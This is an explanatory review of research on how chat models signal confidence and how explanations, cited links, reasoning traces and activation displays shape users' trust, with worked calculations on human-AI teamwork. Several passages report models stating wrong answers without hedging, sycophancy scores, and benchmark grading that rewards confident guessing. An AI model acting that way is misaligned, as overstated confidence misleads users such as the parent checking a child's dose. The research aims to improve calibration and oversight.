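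Most users don't ask for a confidence percentage, so they have only the model's wording to go on. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in 25% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones. Hedging therefore barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.56, where 0.5 is chance), and 40% of answers without a hedge were wrong on these questions. Some of the questions left out a detail needed to answer them, such as which person they were about. When models answered anyway, they said that a detail was missing or stated their assumption only 6% of the time.

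### Why training can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace confident guesses to both stages of training. Pretraining teaches a model the patterns of language, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

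Pretrained models can still be well calibrated. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that the probabilities it assigned to answers closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance does. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong.

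They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would then lose 0.6 points on average, so the model should decline, while one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

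Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, developed this into a proposal for "open rubric" tests, which state the penalty for errors and check whether the model declines more questions when the penalty is higher, as a good model should. They want developers to add such rules to established benchmarks, since few pay attention to separate tests of hallucination.

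Some newer tests reward accurate confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is correct and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence incurs a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.25 at 50% confidence. Two recent models scored better than the human tester on these multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated and tended to be underconfident. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models weren't always better calibrated.

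These results show that overconfidence isn't a fixed property of chat models. But a model that gives sensible confidence percentages on a multiple-choice test may still fail to hedge a doubtful claim in conversation, where nobody has asked for a percentage.

### Whether training for consistency could make errors stable

If a developer rewards a model for giving the same answer every time, without checking whether the answer is right, the easiest way for the model to earn the reward is to always give the answer it already favors. The ten replies to the parent, which had split 7, 2 and 1, would then all give 5 milliliters, and semantic entropy would be 0 whether or not that dose is right. The change improves the model if the dose is right, but if the dose is wrong, it removes the disagreement that could have warned parents.

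Published evidence on this danger is indirect. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), models chose words to describe how likely something was. GPT-5.4 was perfectly consistent. Raising the models' temperature made them much less consistent but slightly better calibrated. Making a model more consistent can therefore make its description of a risk slightly less accurate.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Chakrabarti's results suggest that larger models vary less when they are wrong, since average semantic entropy on the first false claim in a run fell from 0.37 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.26 in the largest of the four. But Wu and colleagues found that C3 generally became a better guide to correctness as Llama and Mistral models grew. Their result is more relevant, because consistency can warn of errors only if it differs between right and wrong answers, and Chakrabarti's figures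 cover only wrong ones. Neither study tested the effect of training a model to be consistent.

Better training could also leave mostly errors that the model repeats when asked again, because it may learn to search or decline when its answers would otherwise vary. Users would be better off overall, but they would learn less from asking the same question again. A developer who wants consistency can reduce the risk of repeated errors by rewarding agreement only when the answer is also correct, and by measuring how often the model repeats its errors.

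### What an ordinary user can do

The parent can ask her question two or three times in fresh chats, changing the wording a little and asking for a number each time. If the replies contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but she learns less if they agree. She can also ask for a confidence level, which is useful only for deciding which answers to check first. Telling a model to answer only if it knows isn't enough, as shown by the three birthdays a model gave for Kalai.

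Asking another company's model can reveal errors that the first model would repeat if asked again. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chat models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong. But models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and their search tools may find the same faulty page.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4. If their wrong answers also differ, every answer they agree on is right. Now suppose they share the same misconception on 15 questions and each makes 5 other errors, on different questions. They will agree on 90 answers, of which 15 are wrong. If a user accepts only those 90, 17% of the answers she accepts will be wrong, hardly better than the 20% she would get by accepting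 every answer from one model.

Asking a third chat model about a medicine dose would add little protection against an error the models share. The parent should check the label on the bottle or call a pharmacist, since neither is likely to be wrong for the same reason.

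## How explanations, sources and visible contradictions change users' judgement

When a parent asks Claude for a dose, Claude usually gives reasons for its answer, sometimes includes links, and occasionally contradicts itself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how explanations, links and contradictions affect people's willingness to accept an answer.

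Researchers gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered them all and was wrong half the time, which the participants didn't know. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither. Each participant saw all four combinations twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The researchers let participants open the links but asked them not to search the web.

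| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence in final answer when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

On their own, explanations raised the acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Links raised the acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered that of wrong answers by 10. Participants accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when they had links. Without links they did worse than chance, because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a trial run got wrong.

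Links still protected people only weakly. Those given links accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, and felt surer of their final answers than people who saw a wrong answer on its own.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't and 20% when there were no links. The people who clicked may already have been more careful, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The study's links also led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which a chat product can't guarantee.

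Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes but put Brazil's population at 213 million, just under half of the 430 million it gave for South America. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. This comparison is less secure than the others because it rests on only three questions with contradictions, and people may have found those wrong answers easier to doubt anyway. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers.

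Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT itself. Its first answer was wrong in 13 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. Participants then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources or a challenge to the answer. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 tasks, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Some said they became more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times.

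### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Theta's explanations were ordinary supporting paragraphs. Palod and colleagues compared other kinds of explanation, using exam problems that most participants couldn't solve. They divided 125 high-school graduates into five groups of 25. Each person judged whether eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

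The results include the share of right answers that each group accepted, *h*, and its false trust, *F*. Since half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted is

$$f = h \times \frac{F}{1-F}$$

For the group that saw only answers, *h* was 60.9% and *F* was 46.7%, so *f* was about 53%. The table gives the same calculation for every group.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
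|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 47% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 42% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 45% | 56% |
| Argument in favor | 75% | 58% | 44% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% | 60% |

The paper's abstract describes traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative", but false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer without an explanation. If they are right, the explanations did give participants some useful information. The trace raised the acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only about 2. Another table in the paper gives the acceptance of wrong answers as 54.2% without an explanation and 54.0% with the trace, so the trace may not have raised it.

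Only the arguments for and against lowered acceptance of wrong answers by more than a point or two. But each group judged just 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 53% to 47% amounts to about six judgments, and gaps of that size often arise by chance. The 14- and 15-point rises in acceptance of right answers are less likely to be due to chance.

An earlier experiment gives some support to showing both sides. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 people check factual claims. Those who read a model's explanations were faster than those who used a search engine and about as accurate, but they relied on the model too much when it was wrong. Explaining both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance, but didn't make people significantly more accurate than a search engine did. Combining search results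 with explanations was no better than search results alone.

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the arguments in favor but only 56.5% of the traces. They found the arguments the most plausible account, even though a different model had written them after R1 answered and they did not record how R1 reached its answer. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 43.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

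The summary, which is the closest of these to what ChatGPT and similar products show, made little difference. It raised acceptance of right answers by 4 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones.

### Spotting flaws in written reasoning

Displayed reasoning can protect a user only if she notices its flaws. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 800 people. Each person looked at a picture and a short description of someone's behavior, then read a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behavior was acceptable. In some versions, the researchers removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

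| Reasoning | Participants who said it contained an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People were much worse at noticing missing steps, probably because there is nothing on the page to notice. Missing steps were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six models had written about similar scenes. In the parent's case, the missing step might be the model's assumption about her child's weight.

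People who missed a planted error in the model's reasoning agreed with its verdict almost as much as people who read sound reasoning (4.08 against 4.21 on a seven-point scale). Those who spotted the error agreed less (3.30). Noticing the error may have changed their minds, but people who already disagreed with the verdict may also have looked harder for errors. Participants were asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error, so ordinary users, who get no such prompt, would probably notice fewer.

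Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect contradictions and highlight them for the user. The six models in Park and colleagues' study caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps in reasoning. Prompting the models specifically to look for missing steps raised their detection rate for these to 90%, but they also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

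The layout of the reasoning matters too. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. In one part of the study, participants had to find the step with a planted error, if there was one.

| Format | Chose it as their favorite | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
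| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning picked by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The favorite format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Plain steps did best on both measures. Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for evaluating reasoning critically, which Lim and colleagues contrast with its high rate of false alarms. But participants located 90.5% of the planted errors in that format, so their opinion was at least partly right. Each person judged each format only once in this part, so the differences in false alarms are based on only a few judgments.

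### Showing users the model's activations

If written reasoning can leave things out, a product could instead show users information about the network's internal activations. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built a chat window that does this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small downloadable model. The window displays scores for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy.

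To build the empathy score, the researchers told the model to be empathetic in some conversations and unempathetic in others, and recorded its activations. The difference between the two averages is a list of numbers, **v**, that points from unempathetic to empathetic. Just before each reply, the software takes the current activations, **a**, and calculates how far they point in that direction:

$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}$$

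In a toy network with two neurons, if **v** is (2, 0) and **a** is (1, 3), the score is (1 × 2 + 3 × 0)/4 = 0.5. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that users could compare one trait with another.

In the main part of the experiment, 246 people chatted with a bot for ten minutes and then rated its behavior on the six traits. One group saw a chart that changed after every message, another saw a fixed chart based only on the system prompt, and a third saw no chart. People with a chart gave ratings closer to the model's average scores than people without one did, by about 0.36 standard deviations. Ratings were also closer with the changing chart than with the fixed one, by 0.32 standard deviations. People without a chart became more confident over the study that they could predict the bot's behavior, while people with one did not.

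But the experiment measured accuracy against the same scores that the charts were based on, so someone who remembered the chart would do well even if it were a poor guide to the bot's behavior. One participant ignored the changing chart, called the bot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. This counts as a large error in the study because the bot's average empathy score was −0.38. The bot's replies did read as supportive, though, so it isn't clear that the participant was wrong.

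Karny and colleagues tested the scores separately by writing system prompts that called for different levels of each trait, and the scores followed those levels closely. This shows that the scores respond to instructions, but it doesn't settle disagreements like the one about empathy. Sycophancy, the trait most relevant to whether a user gets a true answer, was the least responsive. In simulated chats with a standard assistant, messages designed to provoke empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, while messages designed to provoke sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. None of the six traits is factual accuracy, so the chart could reassure the parent even when the dose in the answer is wrong.

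### Length, tone and expressions of doubt

Users also take cues from how an answer is written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, and calls the difference the calibration gap. If the model's confidence in an answer is 60% and the user's is 80%, the gap is 20 points. The paper also measures a discrimination gap, which is how much worse people are than the model at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

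With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to express the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. Steyvers describes the underlying problem as a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know" (UC Irvine, 2025).

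This is the best evidence here that expressing doubt can help, but the result depended on researchers matching the words to a useful internal signal. Chat models don't reliably do this themselves. In the hedging tests described earlier, they gave most of their wrong answers without hedging.

Park and colleagues varied tone by swapping words such as "perhaps" for words such as "definitely" without changing the reasoning. The share of people who reported an error fell from 50.4% with hedged wording to 40.5% with confident wording. These figures seem to include reasoning with no planted error, so some of the drop could be fewer false alarms, but the drop was largest for missing steps. Confident wording seems to have made people less watchful, although their stated trust and agreement with the verdict hardly changed.

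The effect of displaying a model's uncertainty also depends on what the uncertainty applies to. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a 2026 experiment, compared three ways of displaying it.

| Where the uncertainty appeared | Effect on users |
|---|---|
| On individual tokens | Agreed with the AI more, with no improvement in spotting errors |
| On relationships stated in the answer | Less confident in their own final answers, and opened fewer links and searched the web less |
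| On the answer as a whole | Less confident in their own final answers |

The results of *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) suggest that detailed warnings can backfire. People may assume the system has already checked every word it didn't mark, or treat the markings as a substitute for checking the answer themselves. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study in which confidence scores made people's trust better calibrated but didn't improve their decisions.

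### Whether cited sources support the claims

The benefit of links in Kim and colleagues' experiment depended on accurate sources. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing AI research tools, defines two measures of how well a product cites its sources:

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\text{citations whose source supports the statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation thoroughness} = \frac{\text{citations whose source supports the statement}}{\text{all pairs of a statement and a source that supports it}}$$

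In its worked example, an answer has seven citations, and four lead to a source that supports the statement, so its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The sources it found could have supported ten correct citations, so its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. The second measure is needed because a model could get perfect accuracy by citing a single well-supported statement and leaving the rest uncited.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited the citations three downloadable models gave when answering open research questions in biomedicine. Another model judged whether each of 4,649 citations of real papers and other records supported the claim attached to it.

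| Model | Citations | Support the claim | Partly support it | Don't support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% |

A second judge, Claude Opus, was more lenient and rated 10.6% of all citations as unsupportive. By either count, nearly all of these models' citations pointed to real sources, but only a minority fully supported the claim. A reader who checks only that a link leads to a real paper on the right subject would miss most of the problems. The audit also found no detectable connection between citing the wrong paper and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded, so readers may learn little about the other claims from one bad citation.

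These were hard questions, and a drug label is much easier to cite correctly than an unsettled research literature. More searching doesn't necessarily make citations more accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested research agents, which combine many web pages into a report with citations. As the agents searched more deeply, the factual accuracy of their citations fell while surface measures of citation quality stayed steady. A longer report with more references can therefore be less reliable than a short one.

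Products can make sources easier to use. Research reviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that people often ignore links to other sites but engage more with evidence inside the answer, for example under a dropdown button. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document using the full text, relevant passages picked out by a tool, or a model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with the full text, with about the same quality. People with the explanations were also fast, but they relied on them too much and made more mistakes, and long answers made the problem worse.

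This suggests that a product should show the parent the line from the label that gives the dose. If it only links to the label, she has to open it and search for that line, and a written assurance that the label agrees with the answer is one more claim from the model.

### Why the results differ

Participants differed in how much they knew about the questions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people's intuitions tended to be wrong, so without an explanation they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Most of Palod and colleagues' participants had no strong view about the exam problems. Those who said they already knew an answer judged 80% of the answers correctly without an explanation. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 47% correctly without an explanation and 59% with the full trace. These subgroups are small, but their results fit the idea that an explanation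 can help people who would otherwise be guessing.

The ability to check the model's answers matters even more. Links gave Kim and colleagues' participants evidence from outside the model, while the exam-takers had only the model's own words. Planted errors create contradictions that a careful reader can find without knowing anything else about the subject, but many real errors, such as a misread label, don't.

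The model's error rate affects which display looks best. If a model is right with probability *a*, and people accept a share *h* of its right answers and *f* of its wrong ones, their share of correct decisions is

$$ah + (1-a)(1-f)$$

The table applies this to the acceptance rates from Kim and colleagues' experiment. It holds those rates constant for a better model, although people would probably learn to accept more of its answers.

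| Shown with the answer | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 75% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 56% | 65% |
| Explanation | 48% | 63% | 75% |
| Links | 53% | 63% | 71% |
| Explanation and links | 52% | 66% | 77% |

Links alone help users more than explanations do when half the answers are wrong. When 95% are right, explanations help more, because the answers they persuade people to accept are usually correct. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong therefore makes persuasive explanations look more harmful overall than they would be with a good model. It doesn't exaggerate the danger of each wrong answer, though. People accepted 83% of wrong answers that came with an explanation but no links.

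Some studies asked people about their trust and others observed what they did, and the two methods can give different results. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that splits an answer about research papers into separate claims and matches each one to its evidence. People said they trusted the model less after using the tool than after using ordinary citations, but they relied on the model's answers just as much. A survey alone would therefore have suggested that the tool corrected overconfidence in the model. Participants found the extra detail useful but cluttered, and they were short of time.

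The stakes probably matter as well. Palod and colleagues tied 25 cents to each judgment, while Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount regardless of their answers. A parent with a feverish child has far more reason than the participants in these experiments to open the link to the label, but may also be more tired and rushed.

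## Whether explanations improve joint work by people and chat models

People can judge a model's answers slightly better than chance and still get worse results than the model would alone. In the earlier calculation based on Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw explanations and links decided correctly 77% of the time, but they would have been correct 95% of the time if they had accepted every answer.

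A person and a model achieve complementary performance if they do better together than either does alone. Suppose a pharmacist and a chat model answer the same 100 questions. The model gets 80 right and the pharmacist 70. Both are right on 60, only the model on 20, only the pharmacist on 10, and neither on the last 10. The pharmacist then sees the model's answers and makes the final choice.

| How she settles disagreements | Model's right answers she adopts (of 20) | Her own right answers she keeps (of 10) | Right in total |
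|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Always takes the model's | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| Judges each case fairly well | 17 | 6 | 83 |
| Judges each case after reading persuasive explanations | 19 | 1 | 80 |

She beats the model only if she keeps more of her own right answers than she rejects of the model's. In the fourth row she keeps 6 and rejects 3, for a gain of 3. The explanations in the last row lead her to adopt two more of the model's right answers but also to give up five of her own, so she no longer beats the model. She still gets 80 right, ten more than she would alone, so a study that compared only those two scores would report that the explanations worked well.

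### Experiments before and after chat models

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in much of the earlier research, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. To avoid this weakness, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test.

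On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Adding explanations did not change this significantly (88%). The pattern was the same on the other two tasks, book reviews and logic questions. Explanations tended to help when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews they helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes themselves.

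Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks with different scoring, they used a measure called Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{average score of the team} - \text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the team scored 2.3 points lower.

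| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | 0.19 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was significant. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference in either of the first two comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers spend less effort on both.

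An experiment that used the same setup for different tasks helps explain the last two rows of the table. At spotting fake hotel reviews, an AI was 73% accurate and people were 55% accurate. Together they reached 69%, worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. If so, human oversight adds least on the subjects people know least about, and they are most likely to ask for help with those subjects.

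Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI, not chat models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) analyzed 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked small samples. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

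This time, working with AI raised people's performance more when the AI explained itself, but the researchers report no similar advantage over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This is what one would expect if explanations mainly persuade people to follow a model that is usually better than they are. The link may also have nothing to do with explanations, since the experiments that included them may have differed in other ways, and the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests.

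The results in medicine are similar but less certain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians working with a language model did not always do better than the model alone. The quality of medical documentation improved, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. Three studies that measured time found no overall saving. Wang and colleagues recommend interfaces that show uncertainty and make the model's output easier to verify.

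### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

One theory attributes many of these disappointing results to the effort of checking the AI's answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this theory in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and that route went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

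In the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. In small and medium mazes the route made no clear difference, probably because people could solve those easily. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, even in the largest mazes, because they took so much work to follow. When the researchers colored the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

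A simple calculation shows why effort and reward both matter. Let *q* be the chance that the model is wrong, *L* the cost of accepting a wrong answer, *C* the cost of doing the task oneself and *c* the cost of checking the model's answer. If checking always reveals an error, and the user then redoes the task correctly, the expected costs are

$$\text{accept: } qL \qquad \text{check: } c + qC \qquad \text{redo: } C$$

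Suppose a task takes a programmer 20 minutes. The table gives the expected cost of each choice in minutes, with the cheapest in bold.

| Situation | Accept | Check | Redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong 20% of the time, error costs an hour, check takes 2 minutes | 12 | **6** | 20 |
| Same, but check takes 10 minutes | **12** | 14 | 20 |
| Same as the second row, but error costs two hours | 24 | **14** | 20 |
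| Same as the first row, but model wrong 2% of the time | **1.2** | 2.4 | 20 |

Giving written directions in a maze is like the case in the second row, where checking takes too long to be worthwhile. Paying more for correct answers is like the case in the third. In the last row, the model is wrong so rarely that a two-minute check is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than two hours.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations produce complementary performance, where the team beats both the person and the AI working alone, only when they help people verify the answer. The paper lists 29 results from earlier studies. In five of them the explanation made checking possible, and the team achieved complementary performance in all five. In 21 of the others it did not. In the remaining three it did, but people did as well without the explanations. The pattern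 is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, and the studies' results were already public.

On this theory, an unfaithful explanation can still help with a single decision if the user can confirm the answer from it. Even a poor model can be useful if its answers are easy to check. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its users can always tell when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the AI's correct answers and work out the rest, reaching an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

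The mazes were unusually well suited to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. With a chat model, users can find flaws more easily in some tasks than in others.

| What the model provides | Quick check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Route through a maze | Follow the line | If the route is blocked, whether another exists |
| Legal claim with a quoted judgment | Find the passage in the judgment | Whether later rulings changed the law |
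| Program that passes a test | Run the test | Whether it works in cases the test doesn't cover |
| Medical judgement with reasons | Compare the reasons with the patient's record | Whether the judgement is right |

Suppose a lawyer asks a chat model whether a clause in a lease is enforceable, and the model answers no and quotes a judgment. She can look up the passage in a few minutes and find out whether the case was invented or misquoted. But the passage won't show whether a higher court has since reversed the judgment. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem with mazes. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit doesn't answer it, and they expect an explanation to help only if it shows the shortest route to each exit. The lawyer would likewise need the later cases that discuss the judgment.

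A passing test can be just as incomplete. The randomNum function from the Gemma example returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2. If a programmer who wants numbers from 2 to 10 runs it once and checks that the result is in range, the test will pass nine times in ten despite the error. If she runs it 50 times, there is only a 0.5% chance that every result will be in range. The model can write such tests too, but if it misinterprets her request, its tests may contain the same mistake as its program.

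The medical judgement is the hardest to check. A doctor deciding whether to send home a patient with chest pain can confirm that the model has the age and test results right. To check its judgement, she has to weigh those facts herself, which is the task she wanted help with. The parent's question about ibuprofen is also medical, but the answer is easy to check because the dose is on the label.

### Knowing what a model is good at

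Many important decisions are more like the doctor's than the parent's, and this is a serious objection to relying on verification. Fok and Weld accept that most tasks have no easy check. They also think that accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones is the wrong standard for such decisions. For example, an AI might predict that two loan applicants with identical records will both repay, when only one does. By that standard, a bank that followed the AI's advice was right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart.

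Fok and Weld propose that people should rely on the model only when it is more likely than they are to be right, given what they know at the time. This is a better way to judge a single decision, and over many decisions a good strategy should still produce more right answers. The strategy requires knowing where the model does well. Fok and Weld compare this to a photographer who uses automatic exposure most of the time but overrides it in snow, where she knows it tends to fail.

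Such knowledge can produce complementary performance even if nobody can check a single answer. Suppose the pharmacist's 100 questions are of two kinds.

| Kind of question | Model right | Pharmacist right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 about standard doses | 49 | 32 |
| 50 about patients with several illnesses | 31 | 38 |
| All 100 | 80 | 70 |

If the model answers the first kind and the pharmacist the second, they get 49 + 38 = 87 right, compared with the 83 she got by judging each disagreement, and with less work. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives this idea some support, since teams that divided the work did better against both comparisons. As with explanations, though, the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

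In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling people about an AI's strengths and weaknesses helps. They had 272 people use details such as age, job and education to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was a conventional statistical model, not a chat model. They trained a second, simpler model on the AI's mistakes to find where it was weak. One group saw how accurate the AI was for similar Californians, for example 82.5%.

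| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, getting one or two more predictions right out of 40. On average, both groups also slightly outperformed the AI alone, which was right on 80% of these cases, but the researchers didn't test whether that difference was due to chance.

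The information helped only when it was accurate. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases, which the researchers had chosen so that the figures were a useful warning on four and falsely reassuring on the other four. Compared with people who saw only the AI's prediction, those who also saw its accuracy for similar people had about 45% lower odds of following the AI when the figure was a warning. When the figure was falsely reassuring, the odds were almost twice as high for this group and nearly three times as high for people who saw the AI's confidence. Behzad and colleagues think disclosing weaknesses may work slightly better than showing confidence, but the differences between these two groups weren't significant.

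This would be harder to do for a chat model. The researchers could group similar people only because they had the same few details about each one. A maker could still publish error rates for common kinds of question, such as those about medicine doses for children.

### Checking the work of agents

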